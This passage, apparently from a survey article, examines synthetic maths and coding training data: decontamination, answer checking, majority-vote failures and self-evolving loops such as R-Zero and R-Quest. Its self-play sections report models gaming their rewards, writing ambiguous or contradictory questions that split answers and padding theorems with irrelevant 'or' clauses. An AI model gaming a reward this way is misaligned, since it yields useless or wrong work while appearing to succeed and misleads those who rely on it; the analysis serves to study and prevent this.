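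Another removed question differs from its test question in one word. The test question asks for the number of triplets (a, b, c) of rational numbers that are the roots of x³ + ax² + bx + c = 0, and the generated question replaces "rational" with "real". Toshniwal and colleagues list the two as paraphrases, but the test question has three solutions and the generated one has four. Removing the generated question was still sensible, since most of the steps in solving the two are the same. But a model that misses such a difference when comparing questions could also miss it when solving them.

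The search protects only the test sets it covers. It did not cover Omni-MATH, a benchmark released after training had finished, and about 1.4 percent of that benchmark's questions turned out to be in the training data.

### New problems from a list of topics

Problems based on seeds tend to resemble the seeds. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CHIMERA*, start from topics instead:

1. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, lists topics in eight subjects, 1,179 in total. Mathematics accounts for almost half of the finished problems.
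2. For each topic, GPT-5 writes problems at PhD level or above, each with a solution and a short answer.
3. GPT-5 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, read each problem and its answer. Both must find that the problem is clear, that it has exactly one answer, and that the given answer is correct.
4. Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model, solves the problem without seeing the answer.
5. A model judges whether the two final answers match. Its prompt forbids it to solve the problem or to argue for a different answer.

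The process produced 9,225 problems and cost about $2,000 in OpenAI model fees. Zhu and colleagues describe the two checkers in step 3 as independent, but one of them wrote the problem and both come from the same company. Both checkers also see the proposed answer, which makes them more likely to accept a wrong one. Step 4 is a better test because a model from another developer has to find the answer itself.

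However, a problem that fails step 4 can still be used for training. Problems with matching answers go into supervised fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. That model then attempts each of the remaining problems eight times, and if any attempt matches GPT-5's answer, the problem is added to the reinforcement learning data. This can recover good problems that Qwen3-235B got wrong, but it can also let in wrong answers. If GPT-5 made a mistake that the small model makes 10 percent of the time, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one of the eight attempts will repeat it.

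The table compares the checks in the two pipelines.

| What is checked | OpenMathInstruct-2 | CHIMERA | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Rules for malformed text | Approval by GPT-5 and o4-mini | The text is well formed, or two models noticed no fault |
| Answer | Most frequent of 32 | Approval by GPT-5 and o4-mini | The model tends to give this answer, or two models accept it |
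| Solution | Reaches the most frequent answer | Reaches GPT-5's answer | The last line is as expected |
| Overlap with tests | Paraphrase search in four test sets | Count of word sequences shared with two test sets | No close match that this method can find |

CHIMERA's overlap count found almost no overlap, but it would also have missed the question about Alice and Bob. The count covers GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Zhu and colleagues don't report one for the maths competitions, where the trained model improved most.

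### How good are the new problems?

Zhu and colleagues did no large human check because, they say, finding experts in so many subjects would cost too much. Instead, they had models rank problems in sets of three, each with one human-written problem from Humanity's Last Exam, one by GPT-5 and one by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The best problem in each set got 3 points and the worst got 1. With o4-mini as the judge, the human problems averaged 1.14, GPT-5's 2.67 and Gemini 3 Pro's 2.20. Scores were similar with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

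I wouldn't read much into this ranking. The human problems came last almost every time, which suggests that the judges were rewarding tidy, explicit writing. GPT-5's problems also had an unfair advantage with o4-mini, which had already approved them in step 3. And ranking problems doesn't test whether their answers are right.

A second argument for the quality of the CHIMERA problems is that they are hard. Before training, the small Qwen model solved 37.5 percent of them, compared with about 88 percent in three older collections. As with the physics problems, though, some of the failures may come from wrong reference answers. *NeMo-Inspector* (2025) gives an idea of how common that can be. Its developers hand-checked samples of the questions that a model had answered incorrectly in GSM-Plus, a collection of altered school maths problems. They found that 47 percent were bad samples before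 they cleaned the collection and 20 percent afterwards. These figures cover only the model's failures, so the collection as a whole was presumably much better.

The results of training on CHIMERA are more encouraging. The small model's score rose from 65.8 to 70.1 percent on GPQA-Diamond and from 57.3 to 67.0 percent on the November 2025 round of the HMMT maths competition. To separate the effect of the problems from that of the solutions, Zhu and colleagues took an equal number of problems from an older collection, OpenThoughts, and had Qwen3-235B solve those too. Training on CHIMERA still gave higher scores, by an average of 2.5 points over seven benchmarks.

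The same experiment suggests that the solutions mattered even more. Training on the full OpenThoughts collection with its original solutions had lowered the GPQA-Diamond score to 41.9 percent, while training on a much smaller sample of the same problems with the new solutions raised the score to 67.1 percent.

### Problems without a right answer

Forward generation typically goes wrong by producing ill-posed problems, because the model doesn't start from something that has a solution. It may leave out a condition or add one that conflicts with the rest, and then sampling more solutions only adds more wrong answers to choose from.

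In the version of Mia's problem with 5 packs of unknown size and 2 pencils given away, a model that tends to answer every question may count each pack as one pencil and answer "3". If all 32 solutions do this, the vote is unanimous even though the problem can't be solved.

An early version of the benchmark *MathClean* stated that about half of certain generated pairs are incorrect. The revised version, *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), no longer contains that figure, so it shouldn't be used as an error rate. Shen and colleagues estimate that less than 30 percent of their generated questions were flawed. Their estimate has a clearer basis, but it depends on which models write the questions.

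*MathDebugger* measures how well models notice faults in maths questions. Liang and colleagues had three models write deliberately faulty questions, 500 for each of four types: unclear wording, missing conditions, contradictions, and unrealistic results such as a fractional number of people. They mixed these with 2,000 sound questions. The best of the 14 models tested scored about 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

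Some contradictions are hard to spot because they appear only when all of a problem's conditions are considered together. One geometry question states that an angle is either 30° or 45°, but its other conditions fix the angle at a single value that conflicts with this. OpenAI's o1 missed the contradiction because it treated both options as plausible and checked only that each step made sense by itself.

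I think it is misleading to conclude, as Liang and colleagues do, that wrong answers are easier to detect than faulty questions because most models score above 75 percent on answers. Of the 800 answers to their simpler questions, 637 are right, so a checker that approved every answer would score 79.6 percent. Only three of the 17 systems they tested beat that, and the best scored 82.4 percent. The other 14 rejected more right answers than wrong ones. On the harder questions, where fewer answers are right, most systems did score higher than a checker that approved everything.

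### Checking a question piece by piece

Shen and colleagues improve detection by breaking the task up. A model splits the question into separate conditions and a goal, and the pipeline then runs five checks:

1. Is it a genuine question, without stray instructions such as "please rewrite" or its own answer?
2. Is the language and formatting correct?
3. Does each condition make sense alone? A negative area doesn't.
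4. Can all the conditions be true at once?
5. Do they suffice to reach the goal? A question that asks for the sum of a polygon's interior angles has to say how many sides it has.

This raised o4-mini's accuracy from 73.3 to 79.2 percent and DeepSeek-R1's, a Chinese open model, from 69.4 to 74.8 percent. The language check contributed most. Without it, the share of sound questions among those o4-mini accepted fell from 80.9 to 74.5 percent. Without the check for missing conditions, the share fell to 79.5 percent, but the balance between good questions kept and bad ones removed improved a little. That check evidently rejects many sound questions too.

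Shen and colleagues also required several models to agree. The table shows the pass rates calculated from their published results. The last column gives the filter formula's result for a batch in which a quarter of the questions start out flawed.

| Who must accept the question | Sound questions kept | Flawed questions kept | Flawed share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86% | 31% | 11% |
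| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 16% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 11% | 6% |
| Five models | 51% | 6% | 4% |

Each additional model helps less than the one before. Going from four models to five removed 5 more flawed questions, but also 36 more sound ones. The real rates could differ, because the benchmark contains a disproportionate number of questions that a model had already flagged as suspicious.

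Models that are good at solving problems aren't reliably good at spotting faulty ones. Liang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which Alibaba specialised for maths, detected fewer faulty questions than the general model of the same size (68.0 percent accuracy against 72.3 on the simpler questions). They report a similar gap for models trained to reason at length, but the evidence for those is weaker. QwQ-32B, the worst of them, gave no readable verdict in 38 percent of cases, and in Shen and colleagues' tests the same family of models did better than most others when the task was split into steps.

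When Liang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o to correct faulty questions, both fixed at least 90 percent of the unclear and unrealistic ones but only about half of those with contradictions or missing conditions. Telling the models the type of fault raised the success rate on these two harder types by 2 to 5 percentage points. If a pipeline can generate another question for a fraction of a cent, discarding faulty questions seems better than repairing them.

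### Why a vote can be confidently wrong

A majority vote removes mistakes that differ from one solution to the next. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly only 20 percent of the time and its wrong answers are all different. With 32 solutions, the right answer will get about six votes and each wrong answer will get one. This is why OpenMathInstruct-2 could do without a minimum level of agreement.

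Voting can do worse than taking a single solution when the wrong answers are all the same. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60 percent, the right answer wins a vote of 32 solutions only 9 percent of the time and ties another 7 percent. Sampling more solutions would make this worse, because the vote becomes more likely to pick the answer the model gives most often.

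The model is usually wrong on both problems, but only one of them has a single tempting mistake, such as forgetting that a warehouse can hold more stock at the start of a period. A reader can't tell which case applies from the size of the majority. In Ding's test of GPT-4.1 on hard science questions, even answers with at least 80 percent agreement were wrong almost half the time. On easy questions, such a majority would be much stronger evidence that the answer is right, because a model that makes few mistakes is unlikely to repeat one often enough to form a majority.

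A higher voting threshold therefore removes errors from the easy problems in a dataset but helps much less with the hard ones. It may even select for problems with a common mistake, since a hard problem without one tends to split the vote. An answer from a different model, as in step 4 of CHIMERA, is more informative if that model doesn't tend to make the same mistake.

### Joining problems with known answers

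A pipeline can avoid the vote by assembling new problems from old ones. Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *HERMES*, did this to teach a small model to divide work among copies of itself. One of their problems has two unrelated parts:

- Let f(n) be the sum of the digits of n² + 1. Start with 1990 and apply f a hundred times. Call the result m.
- Let p be the number of four-digit numbers whose digits add up to 12.

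The task is to find the remainder when m + p is divided by 1000. Applying f repeatedly, starting from 1990, gives 20 and then cycles through 5, 8 and 11. The hundredth value is 11. There are 342 numbers of the second type, so the answer is 11 + 342 = 353.

If the answers to both parts are known, a program can compute the answer to the joined problem, so no model has to solve it. However, errors in the original answers add up. If 2 percent of them are wrong, about 4 percent of the joined problems will have a wrong answer, as will almost 10 percent of chains of five problems. The operation that joins the parts also has to work on both answers. Taking a remainder, for example, makes sense for two whole numbers but not if one of the answers is an interval or a formula.

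Joined problems are also an odd sample of mathematics, since the only reason to add these two numbers is to make a training problem. They were built this way deliberately, because independent parts are easy to give to separate copies of a model. Adding 500 synthetic problems, some joined like this and others built to reward checking or repeated attempts, raised accuracy on competition problems from 46.3 to 47.3 percent. Adding 500 rephrased problems instead gave 45.6 percent. These differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

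### Coding problems and their tests

A coding problem usually has many correct solutions, so comparing the text of programs is pointless. A pipeline therefore has a model write tests as well. Each example then consists of a problem, a program and a set of tests, any of which can be wrong.

A coding task might be to return the largest even number in a list of whole numbers, or −1 if there is none. A model writes a program that starts with −1 as its best result, goes through the list, and replaces the best result whenever it finds a larger even number. The program correctly returns 8 for [3, 8, 5] and −1 for [3, 5]. For [−4, 3, −2] it should return −2, but it returns −1 because both even numbers are less than the starting value.

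Instead of listing expected results, a model can write a specification, which is a rule that every correct result must satisfy. A plausible one for this task is:

- The result is either −1 or an even number from the list.
- No even number in the list is larger than the result.

For [−4, 3, −2], the program's wrong result satisfies both conditions. It is −1, and neither −4 nor −2 is larger than −1. The program meets the specification for every possible list, so testing millions of lists wouldn't expose the bug, and even a formal proof that the program meets the specification would be valid. Both the program and the specification fail to account for negative even numbers. The specification should have allowed −1 only when the list contains no even number.

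Ordinary tests can fail in the same way. If a model runs its own program to find the expected results, the expected result for [−4, 3, −2] will be −1, and the program will pass despite its bug. If the model works out the expected results from the problem text instead, it may get −2 and catch the bug, but it may also get other results wrong. If it writes ten tests, and each has a 3 percent chance of having the wrong expected result, all ten will be right only 74 percent of the time, so about a quarter of correct programs will fail at least one test.

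The consequences depend on where the fault is:

| Fault | What happens when the program runs | Effect on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong program, sound tests that cover the bug | Fails | The pipeline discards a bad pair |
| Wrong program, tests that don't cover the bug | Passes | A bad pair enters the data |
| Right program, wrong test | Fails | The pipeline loses a good pair |
| Program and tests with the same mistake | Passes | A bad pair enters the data, with tests that seem to confirm it |
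| Ambiguous problem | Depends on the reading | The tests enforce a reading that the problem doesn't state |

A wrong test does more damage in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning, where the pipeline uses the tests only once, to choose a program. If one of the tests for the even-number task expects −1 for [−4, 3, −2], every correct program fails and only programs with the bug earn a reward.

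Tests can also check for something that the problem never mentions, so a program can follow the problem exactly and still fail. Badertdinov and colleagues found this in real software projects, where tests called functions by names that the description left out. A model that invents the whole task can also write such tests. For the even-number task, it might write a test that expects an error message for an empty list, although the problem specifies −1 if there is no even number. It might also write a test that expects text entries to be skipped, although the problem allows only whole numbers.

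When a program fails a test, running it doesn't show whether the program or the test is wrong. Some pipelines could settle this with another vote, by generating many programs and keeping the result that most of them return. That would catch a mistake in a single expected result, but it wouldn't help with the even-number task if most of the programs start from −1.

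## Models that train on questions they invent

In a self-evolving loop, a model writes questions, trains on them and then writes new ones for the next round, whereas the pipelines for maths and coding problems use the same question-writing model throughout. Training in the loop also rewards the model for writing questions that seem useful, so if faulty questions seem useful, it writes more of them each round.

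### The loop in R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one model and no training problems. One copy writes maths questions and the other solves them. Each round has three steps:

1. The question writer trains while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the writer's reward depends on how evenly the answers split.
2. The writer produces 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. The pipeline keeps the question if between three and seven of the ten answers match that label.
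3. The solver trains on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning, earning a reward whenever its answer matches the pseudo-label.

If p is the share of the ten answers that match the most frequent one, the writer's reward for a question is

max(0, 1 − 2|p − 1/2| − r)

The penalty r, which discourages repetition, is the share of the current batch taken up by questions with similar wording. Without the penalty, the reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 when eight agree and 0 when all ten agree.

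Huang and colleagues chose this reward because earlier research suggests that a model learns most from tasks it gets right about half the time. They call p the solver's accuracy, but it only measures agreement, since the loop has no right answers to check against. The target may not be ideal even where p measures accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Chae, Alam and Rastogi tried the same target in *Absolute Zero* (2025), a similar loop for coding tasks in which running the code supplies the right answer. Final accuracy fell by 2 percent.

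R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 percent over three rounds, but the score fell to 46.5 percent in the fourth. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round.

### Why a faulty question can look usefully hard

The table shows how the reward and the filter would treat four questions. The answers are invented, and the rewards ignore the repetition penalty.

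| Question | The solver's ten answers | Reward | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: Mia buys 5 packs of 3 pencils and gives 2 pencils away. How many pencils are left? | 13 ten times | 0 | Discards it |
| Ambiguous: Mia buys 5 packs of 3 pencils and gives 2 away. How many pencils are left? | 13 six times, 9 four times | 0.8 | Keeps it with the label 13 |
| Contradictory: Mia buys 5 packs of 3 pencils, 16 pencils in all, and gives 2 pencils away. How many are left? | 14 five times, 13 four times, 16 once | 1 | Keeps it with the label 14 |
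| A sound but difficult question | The right answer five times, five different wrong answers | 1 | Keeps it with the right label |

The second and third questions need no difficult maths, but they receive about the same reward as the last one. Leaving out a word is much easier for a small model than inventing a good competition problem. The solver then learns from the ambiguous question to pick the more popular reading instead of detecting that there are two.

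Huang and colleagues expected their filter to remove many ill-posed questions, because very low agreement among answers often means that a question is ambiguous or its label unreliable. The filter does remove questions whose answers scatter widely, but a question with two plausible readings tends to fall in the middle of the accepted range. The upper limit also removes the questions most likely to be sound, those on which eight or more answers agree.

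### The labels get worse

Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the pseudo-labels by comparing them with answers from stronger models. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar measurement for a loop that writes and answers questions about images. The table shows the percentage of pseudo-labels that matched the judge's answer.

| Round | R-Zero, judged by GPT-4o | R-Zero, judged by Gemini | VisPlay, judged by ChatGLM-Flash |
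|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 61.0 |
| 4 | – | 42.2 | – |

The two R-Zero columns differ by 8 to 14 points in the same round, so the levels depend heavily on the judge, but the decline appears in all three columns. If anything, these figures are too high, because the judge's answer counts as correct even when the question has no correct answer.

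Both teams attribute the decline to harder questions, on which a majority vote is less reliable. That is probably part of the explanation, but in *VisPlay* the accuracy of any one model fell by only 3 to 4 points between the first and third sets of questions, while the accuracy of the labels fell by 11. An increase in ambiguous or contradictory questions could account for some of the difference, but He and colleagues didn't check for them.

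The average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images and text, rose from 30.6 to 47.3 percent over the same three rounds, while the labels got worse. More than two-fifths of the gain came from one yes-or-no benchmark, where the score rose from 32.8 to 90.5 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the original model was probably failing to answer in the expected form, and even unreliable labels can teach a model to use that form.

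Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main reason R-Zero eventually declines. Their smallest model peaked when 71 percent of its labels were correct, but the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49 percent were. They suggest that a model trained only on its own output may lose variety or reinforce its own biases. The difference between the models doesn't rule out wrong labels as a cause, since fewer of them may be enough to make a smaller model decline.

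Using one model for both roles made the results worse. The share of correct labels fell from 63 percent in the first round to 33 percent in the third, and performance declined after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

### Most of the questions become invalid

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the questions instead of the labels. Their team includes *R-Zero*'s first author. They ran the loop on Qwen3-4B-Base and had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, judge 200 randomly chosen questions from each round. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth.

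The filter made this worse. Only 27.64 percent of the fifth-round questions it kept were valid. If that figure comes from the same 200 questions, it must represent 34 valid questions out of 123. The filter would then have kept 43 percent of the valid questions and 74 percent of the invalid ones. In the filter formula, e would be larger than s, so picking questions at random would have given the solver a better training set.

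Yet R-Zero does worse without its filter. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the average maths score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 percent and the average on general reasoning from 31.2 to 26.7. They credit the filter partly with removing ill-posed questions. The validity figures make that unlikely, at least in later rounds, so the filter probably helps by removing questions that are too easy to teach the solver anything.

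Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Sol label a larger sample, drawn equally from the solver's training questions in all five rounds. After they discarded questions whose answers they couldn't verify, 1,317 of the remaining 2,240 were invalid:

| Fault | Share of invalid questions |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | 28.9% |
| No solution | 27.5% |
| Ambiguity | 23.9% |
| Missing information | 13.7% |
| Poorly formed | 5.5% |
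| Other | 0.5% |

More than half of the invalid questions are contradictory or have no solution, so no majority vote can label them correctly. The exact shares depend on the judgment of one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, under strict criteria that also counted questions as invalid if they were open-ended or if the model couldn't judge them reliably.

### Repairing the questions

To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second, keeping each question in the same area of maths and changing its difficulty as little as possible.

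The two models did about equally well early in training and then diverged. The model trained on the original questions finished with an average of 46.54 percent on seven maths benchmarks, while the one trained on the repaired questions reached 49.91 percent. The untrained model scored 46.17 percent in the same evaluation, so training on the original questions had almost no lasting benefit, although 60 percent of them were valid.

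This is better evidence than the parallel decline in validity and performance, because the two sets differ only in the 507 questions. But a much stronger model both decided which questions were invalid and rewrote them, and its versions may be clearer or more instructive than the questions the small model got right by itself. A third version with the 507 questions removed would have helped. A score close to 49.91 would have meant that the invalid questions did damage, and a score close to 46.54 that most of the gain came from the extra good questions.

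### The same few questions in different words

The questions also become repetitive. Once the writer finds a kind of question that splits the solver's answers, the safest way to earn more reward is to write variations on it. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol group 200 of the fifth-round questions that had passed the filter by both their mathematical setup and what they asked for. The three largest types made up 59.5 percent of the sample. In a similar analysis over several rounds, the share of the five largest types rose from 17 percent in the first round to 69 percent in the fifth.

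R-Zero's repetition penalty should prevent this, but it compares only wording, using the BLEU score from machine translation. If two questions about the same sequence use different letters and start counting from different numbers, the penalty treats them as unrelated. BLEU split the largest type in the sample into 22 clusters. If a type made up 30 percent of a batch, each of its questions should lose 0.3, but if BLEU split them evenly into 22 clusters, each would lose only about 0.014. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also describes the penalty as encouraging only surface variety.

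Word counts can also mislead when questions get longer. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured variety in R-Zero's questions by the number of different word pairs. Variety fell by almost half in the first 50 training steps and then seemed to recover. But the questions had also become extremely long, and a long question contains more word pairs even if its content isn't new. They think the extra length, more than any deeper reasoning, also made the questions harder to answer.

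Repetition shifts the distribution of questions but is not itself an error in a problem-solution pair. In R-Zero, though, repetition and pair errors probably reinforce each other, because an inherently ambiguous type of question can keep splitting the solver's answers long after the solver has mastered the maths.

### Rewarding valid and new questions

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reject bad questions. They trained it on 1,943 of the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled. It earned 1 for a correct answer or a justified reply of "INVALID", and lost 0.5 for rejecting a valid question. The loop then runs as in R-Zero, but with a different reward for the question writer:

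1. The solver examines each question nine times. If u, the share of "INVALID" replies, is above one half, the writer's reward is 1/2 − u, which is negative.
2. If the question passes, an untrained copy of the original model compares it with eight others from the same batch. If any of them is the same type of question, the reward is 0.
3. Otherwise, the solver answers the question ten times. If s is the share of the most frequent answer, the reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s.

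If six of the nine replies reject the ambiguous question about Mia, its reward is −0.17. If only four reject it and the later answers split evenly, it gets 0.5, the highest reward possible. The method therefore depends on the solver rejecting faulty questions more often than not.

The comparison in step 2 rejects questions of common types more often than questions of rare ones. A question whose type makes up 10 percent of the batch passes about 43 percent of the time, since 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. If its type makes up 30 percent, the question passes only 6 percent of the time.

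The table shows how Qwen3-4B-Base did over ten rounds. The untrained model's average on the maths benchmarks was 46.2 percent.

| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Best average on maths benchmarks | 49.1% (round 3) | 51.9% (round 10) |
| Average after round 10 | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| Valid questions, round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions, round 10 | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Correct pseudo-labels on valid questions, round 10 | 2.1% | 54.7% |

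R-Zero ended far below the model it started from, whereas R-Quest stayed above R-Zero's best score in every round. Checking validity seems to matter more than checking novelty. Performance collapsed in the late rounds without the validity reward, but it declined more slowly without the novelty reward and stayed above the untrained model. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight made the questions more varied but lowered the maths scores, perhaps because it also discouraged harder versions of familiar problems.

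The improvement in the questions is harder to measure than the improvement in scores. GPT-5.6-Sol judged whether the questions were valid, and the solver had learned from the same model's judgments. The writer may therefore have learned to write questions that GPT-5.6-Sol in particular accepts.

The solver also became very strict. On 297 held-out questions, it rejected 86.4 percent of the invalid ones after ten rounds. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 72.9 percent, so it accepted only about 59 percent of the valid ones. If the question writer is trained to avoid rejection, it may stick to questions that look obviously sound, which could exclude good but unusual ones.

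R-Quest relies on a stronger model for its starting data but makes no calls to one once the loop is running. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the starting questions and wrote their reference answers, and 10 percent of the solver's training data in every round comes from that collection. The questions came from five rounds of R-Zero, so the solver learned to recognise faults that the earlier loop had produced. R-Zero had none of this help, so the 17-point gap after ten rounds is between two loops that had different information. However, the initial training alone accounts for little of the gain, since it raised the maths average by less than one point.

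Other recent methods change how the questions are judged. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the writer and solver. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several versions of the solver and gives the writer an extra reward when they disagree. Disagreement between solvers may be a better sign of difficulty than one solver's uncertainty, but ambiguous questions can also cause it. If one version reads "gives 2 away" as 2 pencils and another reads it as 2 packs, the writer still gets the extra reward.

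### Adding a little human data

Yu and colleagues used human examples rather than a judge. The examples came from 1 or 5 percent of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The question writer receives up to five random examples before it writes a new question. The solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions, leaving out those that are very easy or very hard for it.

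The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks of maths and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole of WebInstruct.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| With 1 percent of the human data | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| With 5 percent of the human data | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3% | 56.0% |

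With 5 percent of the data, about 11,600 examples, the larger model did slightly better than General-Reasoner, but the smaller one remained well behind. Unlike R-Zero's questions, the generated questions kept a steady length and variety during training.

Part of the gain may come from the human answers, which the solver also trained on directly, rather than from better questions. Yu and colleagues didn't test the two uses of the data separately. They also kept R-Zero's majority-vote labels and its reward for questions that split the solver's answers. Good examples make the question-writing model less likely to drift into strange questions, but an ambiguous question still gets as much reward as a hard one.

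### When every solution has a checked proof

A proof checker can replace the majority vote. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean this way in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, aiming to solve as many of 3,323 existing formal problems as possible. For each unsolved problem, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model writes a related theorem that should be easier to prove. A second copy makes eight attempts at both the original problem and the new theorem. Lean checks every proof, so the solver can't earn a reward by agreeing with its own mistake. The writer earns no reward for a false theorem, because no attempt can prove it.

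A theorem can have a correct proof and still not be worth proving. An invented example is "For every whole number n, either n² + n is even, or n³ = 7n + 1, or n + 5 is prime." The first part is always true, which makes the theorem true and the other two parts irrelevant. Adding more parts can make the theorem harder for a model, since it has to work out which one to prove. A model rewarded only for writing theorems on which proof attempts have a low but nonzero success rate can therefore earn rewards by adding irrelevant parts, without finding any interesting mathematics.

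When Bailey and colleagues used such a reward, more than 80 percent of the invented theorems had "or" in their conclusions, compared with less than 10 percent of the original problems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver proved many more of these theorems than in the full method, but it solved fewer of the problems the team cared about. In Self-Play SWE-RL, too, sound tests didn't stop the model from inventing superficial bugs.

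Bailey and colleagues therefore added a guide, a third copy of the model that stays fixed and scores each theorem. It rates the theorem's relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and notes whether any of its assumptions are unnecessary. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the score is 0. Otherwise, it is

max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

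where redundancy is 1 if there are unnecessary assumptions and 0 if there are none. The writer's reward is this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty. With the guide, the length of the conclusions and the use of "or" stayed close to those of the original problems.

The team fitted a curve to the results to estimate the share of problems that each version would eventually solve. The estimate was 67.1 percent with the guide and 65.5 percent without it. The difference is small, given that the estimates varied by about 1.1 points when the team refitted the curve to random halves of the data. Starting from an unsolved problem may matter more. Training on theorems that the writer invented with neither a target nor the guide was no better than training on the original problems alone, even though many of the theorems were difficult and every accepted proof was correct.

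A checker can also accept a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other. "If x is greater than 3 and less than 2, then x = 100" has a valid proof in Lean, because anything follows from a contradiction. The equivalent word problem would be ill-posed. The guide might give the theorem a low score for relevance, but its instructions don't tell it to check whether the assumptions can all hold at once.

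Bailey and colleagues wrote those instructions after watching a long trial run and noting what was wrong with the invented theorems, which they told the guide to mark down. This works for faults that someone has already seen, but the writer may produce new kinds of useless theorem as the solver improves. Bailey and colleagues expect that the guide, too, will have to learn during training.

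## What faulty pairs do to the trained model

In the self-evolving loops, faulty questions and falling scores went together, but too much changes from round to round to tell how much damage the faults did. A cleaner experiment keeps the problems fixed and changes only the answers. Two teams ran this experiment with the same model and the same collection of wrong answers, but they disagree about the result.

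### Rewarding wrong answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised for maths. They took the problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. Before this training, they had the model answer each problem 64 times and kept the problems where its most common answer was wrong. They then rewarded the model for giving those wrong answers.

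The table compares this with four other rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 49.4 percent before training.

| An attempt earns a reward if it... | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| gives the right answer | 29.1 |
| gives the majority-vote answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| gives the wrong majority-vote answer | 24.1 |
| wins a coin toss | 21.4 |
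| puts any answer in a box, as the prompt asks | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers produced a gain only 5 points smaller than rewarding right ones, and rewarding answers at random still produced most of the gain. Labels can't explain the gain from random rewards, so Shao and colleagues looked for habits that training had strengthened. Before training, 65 percent of the model's solutions contained Python code, although it had no way to run the code. About 61 percent of those solutions were right, compared with 28 percent of the others. Training with any of the five rewards raised the share with code to around 90 percent, at least for a while. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

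They suggest two further reasons why wrong answers helped. Many were close to the right answer, so the reward often went to mostly sound reasoning. An attempt also had to end in a readable answer to receive any reward.

The result doesn't carry over well to other models. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from wrong answers or got worse. MATH-500 scores may also overstate Qwen's ability. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8 percent. Right answers had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME competition, which is newer than the models. Shao and colleagues warn in the abstract of their 2026 revision that Qwen models can show large gains without any improvement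 in capability.

### Some of the wrong answers were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, of which DeepScaleR listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different notation. They therefore cleaned the collection:

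1. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, listed every valid answer it could find to each problem.
2. A program compared each supposedly wrong answer with this list.
3. GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that the program had missed.
4. The researchers inspected 100 random cases, added any mistakes to GPT-5's prompt, and repeated the process with a new sample. The last sample contained no mistakes.

This removed 16.4 percent of the collection and left 12,769 problems. Invalid answers on GPT-5 Pro's list could only shrink the dataset, but any valid answer it missed could remain among the wrong ones. That may have happened, because if only 16.4 percent of the collection had been right, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more right answers about one time in 100.

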